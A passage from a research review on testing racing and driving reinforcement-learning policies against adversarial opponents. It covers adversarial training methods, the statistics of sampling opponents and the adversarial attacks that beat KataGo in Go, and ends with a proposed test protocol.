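Differences in how well the policies could already drive probably explain much of the disagreement. The ADV-0 policies were still learning, so an attacker fitted to the initial policy soon became outdated. Plan-R1 already drove well and its behaviour changed little, so an attacker fitted to the original policy remained relevant. If this is right, a team repairing a finished racing policy could start with a frozen adversary, while a team training from scratch would need to keep updating the adversary. Both comparisons are small, however,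 and neither used racing.

The ADV-0 paper also proves that an idealised version of its game converges to an equilibrium. The proof assumes an exact solution to each attack problem, whereas the actual method chooses among 32 paths using estimated rewards. In a longer test, none of the five training runs diverged. This is some evidence of stability, but a run can cycle without diverging, as in the corner example.

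### How far the protection carries over

ADV-0 tests its policies on 100 unseen scenes against several attackers. Two of them, CAT and SAGE, are attack methods from other work, and the last follows a simple heuristic. The crash rates are averages over six learning algorithms, with five training runs each.

| Test traffic | Trained on recorded traffic only | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 15.9% |
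| ADV-0 attacker | 37.4% | 28.9% |
| CAT attacker | 36.8% | 27.1% |
| SAGE attacker | 33.9% | 26.3% |
| Heuristic attacker | 31.0% | 21.7% |

Crashes fell about as much against the three outside attackers as against ADV-0's own. Among these defences, this is the best evidence that training against one adversary can also improve robustness to others. The attacks are similar, though, because each involves one car in a recorded scene. In the team's attack tests, that car follows a path chosen before the drive begins, whereas a racing adversary could change its line when its victim moves.

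None of the five kinds of test traffic contains an attacker retrained against the finished policy. The ADV-0 attacker in the table seems to be the version without an updated network, because the policy's average reward against it, 44.60, matches a separate result for that version. The reward against the updated network was only slightly lower, at 43.47, but the policy had trained alongside an attacker of the same kind.

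The protection did not make ordinary driving worse. In recorded traffic, policies trained with ADV-0 completed 74% of their routes on average, compared with 69% for those trained without an attacker. Retraining two existing planners with ADV-0 also cut their average crash rates from 35.7% to 26.3% and from 39.6% to 30.5%. Both planners then strayed further from a target speed of 10 metres per second. The team interprets this as more cautious driving, but the planned paths also covered 14% to 16% more distance, so it isn't clear that the planners slowed down.

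### Variety from old copies and from confusion

Varied opponents helped the league-trained drones, but more variety in training doesn't always improve a policy. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, started with a road-driving policy that had already completed 100 billion steps of self-play. They trained it for another billion steps in several ways and tested each version in the eight kinds of traffic from Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark.

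The original policy averaged 58.53 on the benchmark's interactive scenes. More self-play raised the average to 58.69, and more self-play with earlier versions of the policy driving some of the cars raised it to 58.68, so using the earlier versions gave no extra benefit. One likely reason is that the policy had already trained among cars with randomly varied preferences for speed, comfort and safety, so its earlier versions offered little that was new.

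Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, used self-play to find harder opponents. In each training episode, half of the cars get an extra reward for increasing the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours' policies. The method measures a car's uncertainty by running its network five times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. Because the reward depends on the increase in uncertainty, a car gets nothing extra for approaching a neighbour whose policy is already uncertain. The rewarded cars also keep their normal driving reward, so they are partly competitors and partly adversaries.

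The measure does pick out difficult situations, since the most uncertain cars failed 14.8 times as often as the least uncertain. The effect on driving was mixed:

| Test | Measure | Plain self-play | With uncertainty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dataset (Waymo) | Score | 99.29% | 99.41% |
| Familiar dataset (Waymo) | Collisions | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| New dataset (nuPlan) | Score | 97.97% | 99.12% |
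| New dataset (nuPlan) | Collisions | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| New dataset (Argoverse 2) | Score | 78.03% | 82.39% |

Marvi and colleagues define the score as the share of cars that reach their goal without a collision. If the score and the collision rate covered the same drives, a 9.53% collision rate would leave at most 90.47% of cars without a collision, so the two figures must count different things. The collision rates are weak evidence of a more robust driver because every car in the tests switched to normal driving or replayed a recording, so the policy never faced a car trying to confuse it.

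The method may also miss the weakness that matters most in racing, because low uncertainty shows only that the network's answers agree with one another, and they can all be wrong. For example, a policy that always takes the inside line, because its partners always left it free, could have no uncertainty about that choice and still crash.

### Retrying failures in a different style

CounterPlay changes how the policy responds to opponents and leaves the opponents unchanged. When a car fails in training, the method returns to an earlier moment, chosen using the policy's estimates of how well the drive was going. It then replays the scene with the car driving in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal safely and no other car crashes or leaves the road because of the change. The retry must then succeed again with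 fresh randomness before the policy learns to imitate it.

This raised the average score to 66.61. Most of the gain came from drives in which the original policy had waited too long and run out of time, which made up 23.1% of interactive drives. CounterPlay completed 45.9% of these safely, compared with 4.9% for further self-play training. CounterPlay kept 95.1% of the original policy's successes, slightly less than the 96.3% kept by further self-play training.

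A policy that waits too long could also be fixed by telling it to drive more aggressively, which this one allows. Wei and colleagues tested that too. The table gives the score, followed by the share of drives in which the policy caused a collision:

| Policy | Normal style | Aggressive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.53, 3.75% | 69.85, 4.38% |
| More self-play | 58.69, 2.17% | 69.49, 3.12% |
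| CounterPlay | 66.61, 2.57% | 73.60, 1.92% |

The original policy in its aggressive style outscored CounterPlay in its normal style, so part of CounterPlay's gain comes from more aggressive driving. But when both policies used the aggressive style, CounterPlay scored 3.75 points more and caused fewer than half as many collisions, which is good evidence that it learned when to drive aggressively.

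These tests included no adversary. The eight kinds of traffic were fixed in advance, and the original policy's network drove the cars in four of them. CounterPlay's largest gains came in the other four, so it did more than adapt to cars driven by that network. Among replayed human cars, for example, it gained 10.0 points over additional self-play training. A driver that has learned to stop waiting might still be easier for an adversary to lure into a closing gap. This would be worth testing before using the method in racing.

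### Choosing opponents and tracks by regret

A max-min objective concentrates training on the most damaging adversary, even when no driver could do much better against it. Suppose a policy scores 20 against a car that rams it, where the best possible driver would score 25, and 60 against a car that blocks it, where the best would score 95. The objective would focus on the ramming car, where the policy can gain only 5 points, rather than the blocking car, where it can gain 35.

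Regret measures this room for improvement. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, used it to choose opponents and tracks together. If θ is a track, *o* an opponent, V the expected return and π* the best policy for that track and opponent, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\theta,\, o}\; \left[ V^{\theta}(\pi^*, o) - V^{\theta}(\pi, o) \right]$$

They give an example of why the choice has to be joint, with regrets for three opponents in four environments, which could be tracks:

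| | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 | Track 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

The policy has most to learn from opponent A on track 1, where its regret is 0.6. Choosing the opponent and the track separately, each by highest average regret, would instead select opponent C on track 3, where the regret is only 0.4.

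MAESTRO stores frozen copies of the learner from earlier in training and uses them as opponents. For each copy, it keeps a list of the tracks on which the learner's estimated regret against that copy is highest, where regret is how far the learner falls short of the best result it could have achieved. The copy with the highest regret on its list gets most of the races, and every other copy keeps a small minimum share so that the learner doesn't forget how to race against it. With ten copies and a minimum share of 5%, for example, the chosen copy gets 55% of the races.

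The experiments included two-car races in MultiCarRacing. The learners trained on randomly generated tracks and then raced on unseen Formula 1 circuits. In cross-play, MAESTRO's drivers were more robust than those from other training methods. In a comparison on three circuits, they also outperformed specialists trained directly on the test circuits. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes the racing measures as return, win rate and time spent on the grass, averaged over five training runs.

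These results are useful because they come from car racing experiments that vary the track and the opponent together. But the cross-play opponents were other racing drivers, not adversaries trained against the finished MAESTRO driver, and none of the three measures counts collisions directly. The training opponents were also old copies of one learner, so selecting them by regret was limited to the kinds of driving that learner had already produced.

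The theory's guarantee applies only to two-player zero-sum games in which training reaches an equilibrium, and racing is not zero-sum. The best possible score is also unknown in practice, so the method has to estimate regret. If it underestimates what a good driver could achieve against a blocker, it will treat an avoidable loss as unavoidable and stop training against that blocker.

### Working out who the opponent is

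A driver that could tell a blocker from an ordinary rival would in principle avoid the usual drawback of a defence, which is being too cautious around opponents that aren't hostile. A recurrent network can learn to make this distinction by training against a varied pool of opponents, without needing them to be labelled.

Suppose one rival in five is a blocker. Blockers move to cover the inside early at 90% of corners, and ordinary rivals at 30%. If *b* is the driver's current estimate that the rival is a blocker, seeing an early move changes it to

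$$b' = \frac{0.9\,b}{0.9\,b + 0.3\,(1-b)}$$

One early move by the rival raises the driver's estimate that it is a blocker from 20% to 43%, and three in a row raise it to 87%. If a pass gains 1 point against an ordinary rival and loses 3 in a crash with a blocker, passing is worthwhile on average only when the estimate is below 25%. The driver would therefore attempt a pass at first but hold back after a single early move.

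An adversary can exploit this by leaving the inside open once. The same blocker types leave it open at 10% of corners and ordinary rivals at 70%, so one open corner lowers the driver's estimate that it faces a blocker from 20% to about 3%. The driver then goes for the next gap, and the adversary closes it. Keeping the estimate from falling below 25% prevents this, but a driver with that limit never passes anyone.

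Part of the difficulty is that a driver learns which early signs to trust from opponents that gained nothing by faking them. Even without deception, information about rivals gave uneven benefits in Moustafa and Dusparic's F1TENTH simulations. A fair test of this defence would train an adversary over whole races against the fully trained driver, with a reward that lets the adversary give up ground early to make the driver crash or lose a place later.

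## What a test with few opponents can show

A driver that holds up against such an adversary has survived one opponent, and what follows depends on which of three claims its developers want to make:

| Claim | What can support it |
|---|---|
| Some opponent beats this policy | One opponent that does so repeatedly |
| This policy usually copes with opponents of this kind | A random sample of opponents of that kind |
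| No opponent can beat this policy | A proof, but no finite list of opponents |

A few races can show whether some opponent beats a policy. If a policy crashes in 2% of ordinary races, the chance of five or more crashes in ten races is less than one in a million, so five crashes in ten races against an adversary are not bad luck. This comparison requires races with an ordinary opponent in the adversary's place, which MAD-ARL did not include.

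Researchers who train several adversaries and report the most damaging one also need to retest that adversary in new races. Suppose ten adversaries each have a 10% chance of beating a policy in any given race, and each is tested in 20 races. The chance that at least one of them wins 20% or more of its races is 76%. New races against the chosen adversary remove this selection bias.

### Sampling opponents

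Suppose a share *q* of all opponents of some kind would defeat the policy. If a tester draws *n* of them independently, the chance that none defeats it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Opponents drawn, none of which defeats the policy | Upper bound on the share that would |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
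| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Steiner and colleagues tested their model car against three opponents. A policy could beat three randomly drawn opponents and still lose to most of the others. A single defeat also makes a large difference in a small sample. In a test against ten opponents, it raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of opponents that would beat the policy from 26% to 39%.

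The formula assumes independent draws from a defined population, such as all the cars entered in a competition or all the policies that a training method could produce. Most racing studies use whatever opponents are available. The 20 policies in the drone test pool may count as fewer than 20 independent draws, because some of them probably behave alike. The bound also applies only to the population sampled, so a sample of cars that are trying to win gives no bound on how many hostile cars would succeed.

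### More races against the same cars

Extra races against the same opponent are cheap, but they add less information than races against new ones. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two races against the same opponent. It would be about 0.3 if, for example, a policy won 77% of its races against half of the population and 23% against the other half. With *k* opponents and *m* races against each, the races are worth

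$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent races. For 256 races and ρ = 0.3, this gives:

| Opponents | Races against each | Equivalent independent races |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 13 |
| 16 | 16 | 47 |
| 64 | 4 | 135 |
| 256 | 1 | 256 |

If the policy wins 80% of its races, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points with 256 independent races and 11 points with 13 such races. Running a million races against each of the four opponents would not reduce this error much, because *n*_eff cannot exceed *k*/ρ, which is 13.3 here.

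Having few opponents matters when the tester wants to generalise to others. If the policy will only ever race the four cars in the test, 64 races against each is a good test. Testers also need some repetition to find out whether a particular opponent is dangerous, since one that wins 10% of its races has a 59% chance of losing five in a row.

### Why no list is long enough

Testing more opponents lowers the bound but never brings it to zero. A car can steer and brake in infinitely many ways, and the one driver that reliably beats a policy may be so unusual that random sampling would almost never find it. Training an adversary searches for that driver directly.

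The gap between searching for a damaging attack and sampling one at random may grow with the size of the game. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested attacks that remove some of a card player's moves. A learned attack did 2.2 times as much damage as a random one in a version of the game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a version with 5,531 states. This is only indirect evidence about racing, because a hostile car can't remove its rival's controls. The best evidence that a long winning record can hide a serious weakness comes from the board game Go.

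### Superhuman programs that lose to weak ones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, a freely available program, learned by playing against itself. An early version beat a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and later versions are much stronger. KataGo can choose moves using only its neural network, but it plays better when it also searches ahead. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

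In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo with its weights frozen. The adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but they could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Each started with random weights and trained against increasingly strong versions of KataGo.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. A new rule then stopped KataGo from passing while this could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. The same formula, applied to games instead of opponents, gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the adversary's win rate against that program.

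Wang and colleagues next trained a second adversary against the repaired KataGo. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The thousand earlier games had measured KataGo's results against one opponent very precisely, but they didn't show that a different opponent could beat it.

The second adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program, without the passing rule, when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million per move. Yet human amateurs can beat this adversary. The team's hand-written attacks did not work well against the repaired program, so a test with only those attacks would have made it look robust.

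KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of these games, often until one move before it lost the ring. Marvi and colleagues' uncertainty measure could miss this kind of confident mistake.

As far as Wang and colleagues knew, people had used KataGo since 2019 without exploiting either weakness. But in a forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer recalled that the problem with rings had been discovered in about 2020 or 2021 and that other Go programs shared it.

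A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage over humans. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone head start in a match against KataGo in July 2026 and won 2–1, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026).

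### Attempts to repair the Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested versions with more of this training, along with two other defences. One consisted of nine rounds of training an adversary and then retraining KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

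The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. The number of positions searched per move is in brackets.

| Defence | Wins by an older adversary | Wins by one trained against the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 | 95.7% (4,096) |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0 of 50 (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| The same, to December 2023 | – | 91% (512); another adversary, 65% (4,096) |
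| The same, to May 2024 | – | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | A few per cent | 81% (512); another adversary, 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Most of the new adversaries still used rings, with differences a person would find minor. The adversary that won 91% of its games instead found a way to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason.

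The retrained programs generally still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, so the alternating rounds did not just repeat a cycle, the way they can in the example of passing a car at a corner. But new attacks kept turning up. One new adversary, which had never played against the intermediate versions, won 81% of its games after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train the final program.

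The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. That same adversary won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. The adversary that won 42% at 65,536 positions had used 26% as much computing as its victim. Over the nine rounds, searching for new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against known ones.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since changing the network did not remove it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes that less certain. Its two networks were trained on a million games between strong human players. The ring attack still worked on the conventional one with a probability of 70.44%, so self-play doesn't seem to be necessary for the weakness. For the other, which mixed conventional and transformer layers, the probability was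 23.91%. Both figures come from 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied, not from an adversary trained against the new network. Earlier defences had passed this kind of test before a new adversary beat them.

Go programs still seem to have this weakness. On a livestream in August 2026, the champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best programs by playing messily and pretending to be incompetent, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark was not based on a controlled test, but it matches the published attacks.

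### When an attack fails

A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so an attack may fail because the attacker is weak rather than because the victim is strong. In the alternating experiment, three of the nine adversaries did relatively badly against the programs they had trained to beat. The last adversary beat all of those programs, even when the programs searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three adversaries had got stuck during training and that their victims were no more robust than the final victim.

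Different attack methods also miss different weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues attacked three very simple poker players whose exact exploitability they could calculate. One method combined reinforcement learning with search, and the other searched a few moves ahead using a hand-written poker rule. The table shows how much of the true exploitability each one found.

| Poker player | Learned attacker | Hand-written attacker |
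|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Either method alone would have missed about a third of one player's weakness. The better result for each player is at least 98.9%, which is a good reason to use two unrelated methods and report the more damaging result. The second method need not train an adversary. Samvelyan describes MADRID, which instead searches for situations in which a policy plays badly.

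Giving an attacker more freedom does not always help. The hand-written poker attacker sometimes did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also raise. A racing adversary with full freedom may similarly miss an attack that a more restricted one would find.

### What to report about an attack

The attack budget is how much an attacker can use or control. For a trained adversary, it includes training steps, compute and any search during the race. Tseng and colleagues count a program as more robust if beating it takes more compute. A graph of damage against training would show whether the adversary was still improving when training stopped.

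The adversary's training budget also helps distinguish an attack from ordinary superiority. A Go program trained for longer could beat KataGo just by being better, without exposing a specific flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo beats. In racing, an adversary that wins only because its car is faster reveals little about the victim's policy.

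A report should give the number of training runs, or seeds, including those that failed. The bound for opponents also applies to runs. If five independent runs of an attack method all fail, the method could still succeed in up to 45% of runs. A test of a training method, rather than of one finished policy, also needs several victims, since each may have different weaknesses.

An attacker's access to the victim can greatly change the result. The ring adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, whose network it could query, but only 6.1% and 3.5% against two other strong Go programs it had never trained against. A report should state whether the attacker could see the victim's weights, query its policy, race against it, or only watch recordings of it.

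The adversary's reward matters because an adversary rewarded only for making the victim fail can succeed without revealing a weakness in the victim's policy. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), such an adversary reduced every victim's score to zero in one test game by sabotaging itself. In racing, it could do the same by parking across the track, which would stop nearly any policy. Two other attacks were designed to prevent self-sabotage. A victim trained by self-play scored 0.96 under one and 0.16 under the other, so even these attacks can give different results about whether a policy is robust.

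### Does the lesson carry over to driving?

Go should have been one of the easier games to defend against adversarial opponents, because the programs are superhuman, the legal moves are limited, and self-play against an opponent trained to win is already a form of adversarial training. Yet KataGo's good record did not protect it. Racing policies are often less dominant in their sport and face a much wider range of behaviour, so there is little reason to assume that a good record protects them.

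Driving policies also can't rely on search as much as KataGo can. KataGo lost every game to the ring adversary when it played without search, and fewer when it searched deeply. Many racing policies turn each observation directly into steering and speed commands, so they are closer to KataGo without search. Even a policy that plans ahead could not take an hour over each decision, which is roughly how long KataGo needs to search ten million positions on a good home computer.

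Competitive driving could leave less room for hidden weaknesses than Go. A Go adversary has a lot of control over what its victim sees, because it places about half of the stones, and it can spend a hundred moves preparing a trap. A hostile car controls only its own position and speed, and once it falls behind it may never get another chance to interfere. Physics would also make many strange manoeuvres slow or impossible. However, the weak drone that disrupted the preferred policy of Pasumarti and colleagues needed no elaborate trap.

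Some of the differences between Go and driving make a driving policy harder to defend against adversarial opponents. A perfect Go player would never do worse than the starting position forces it to, and in principle ordinary skill and robustness don't conflict in Go. In racing, however, some collisions are unavoidable, and a driver who is too cautious loses places.

We can therefore infer little from the Go win rates about how often a racing adversary would succeed. But in Go, success against old adversaries was a poor guide to success against new ones, and the same was true for the humanoid runner of Gleave and colleagues. This lesson about testing carries over to racing better than the win rates do, because it does not depend on the rules of the game.

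### What a proof would have to assume

No list of opponents can establish that a policy is unbeatable, so the alternative is a mathematical proof. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) presents a training method with a proof. In that paper, "attack budget" means how much control the attacker has over the other agent, not how much computing power it has. At each step, the attacker controls the other agent with probability ε, and otherwise that agent behaves normally. A hostile driver in full control of its car has ε = 1.

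They first prove a limit on the damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor, the attack can change the victim's expected return by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The return can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), so this limit is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2. When γ = 0.99, that means the attacker controls the other car in fewer than one decision in 200. The limit guarantees nothing against a fully hostile driver, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be loose when γ is close to 1.

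Their training method does cover full control. In its simplest form, the adversary finds a best response to the current victim, the victim takes one small learning step, and the adversary starts again. A more practical form updates both at once but gives the adversary a much higher learning rate. This is meant to avoid the cycling that alternating training can cause. They prove that the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, gets as close as desired to its minimum.

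The proof doesn't need racing itself to be zero-sum, because an attacker that only wants to lower the victim's return makes the contest between them zero-sum. It does make other demands:

- **A finite game.** The policy is a table with a separate entry for every state, and the guaranteed training time grows with the number of states. If a car received only ten lidar distances, each rounded to ten values, it would already have ten billion possible readings.
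- **Good coverage.** The starting positions must make the situations that arise later reasonably easy to reach in training.
- **A single attacker.** One attacker may control several cars, but the team leaves independent attackers with their own interests to future work.

A neural network racing against several rivals on a continuous track meets none of these conditions. The method still did well in experiments that the proof does not cover. In a simulated robot sumo game, the team trained new PPO attackers against the finished policies. The victim trained with two learning rates was harder to beat than victims from self-play, fictitious self-play or adversarial training with a single learning rate. This evidence is useful, but it comes from trained attackers, so it has the same limits as any other attack test.

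Even if all the assumptions held, the result would be the most robust policy available, not an unbeatable one.

Other methods approximate equilibrium play, and Wang and colleagues suggest trying those that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. However, the guarantees of equilibrium play would not hold in a race against a full grid of independent rivals.

A narrower guarantee may be more practical. The passing rule kept KataGo from losing by passing too early, whichever move its network rated highest. A similar rule could keep a racing car out of gaps below a certain width. It would prevent only that mistake, just as the passing rule did not stop KataGo from losing to the next adversary, but its protection would not depend on which opponents were in the test.

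### A minimal test protocol

The following protocol is an inference from these studies' results and the statistics above. None of the studies prescribes it, and its numbers are starting points.

1. Before racing, define the population of opponents, the rules on contact and what counts as a defeat, such as a crash in at least three of ten races.
2. Draw 59 opponents independently from that population, including kinds that were absent from training, and run ten races against each. Publish the result for every opponent. If none defeats the policy, the bound on the share that would is about 5%.
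3. Train adversaries with two different attack methods, five runs each, with a penalty for contact they cause. Allow each run a quarter of the computing that trained the policy, since one of the more expensive Go attacks took 26%. This is the costly step, at two and a half times the policy's own training.
4. Run the same attacks on a policy with a known weakness. If they fail there too, their failure against the tested policy means little.
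5. Choose the most damaging adversary and race it 100 more times. Run the same number of races from the same starting positions with an ordinary opponent in its place.
6. After any retraining, repeat steps 2 to 5. Start the new adversaries from different initial weights, and keep the old ones only as an additional check.
7. Report the sampled opponents and the adversaries separately. If every attack failed, give the methods, budget, seeds, access and reward, and write that these attacks found no weakness, not that the policy has none.
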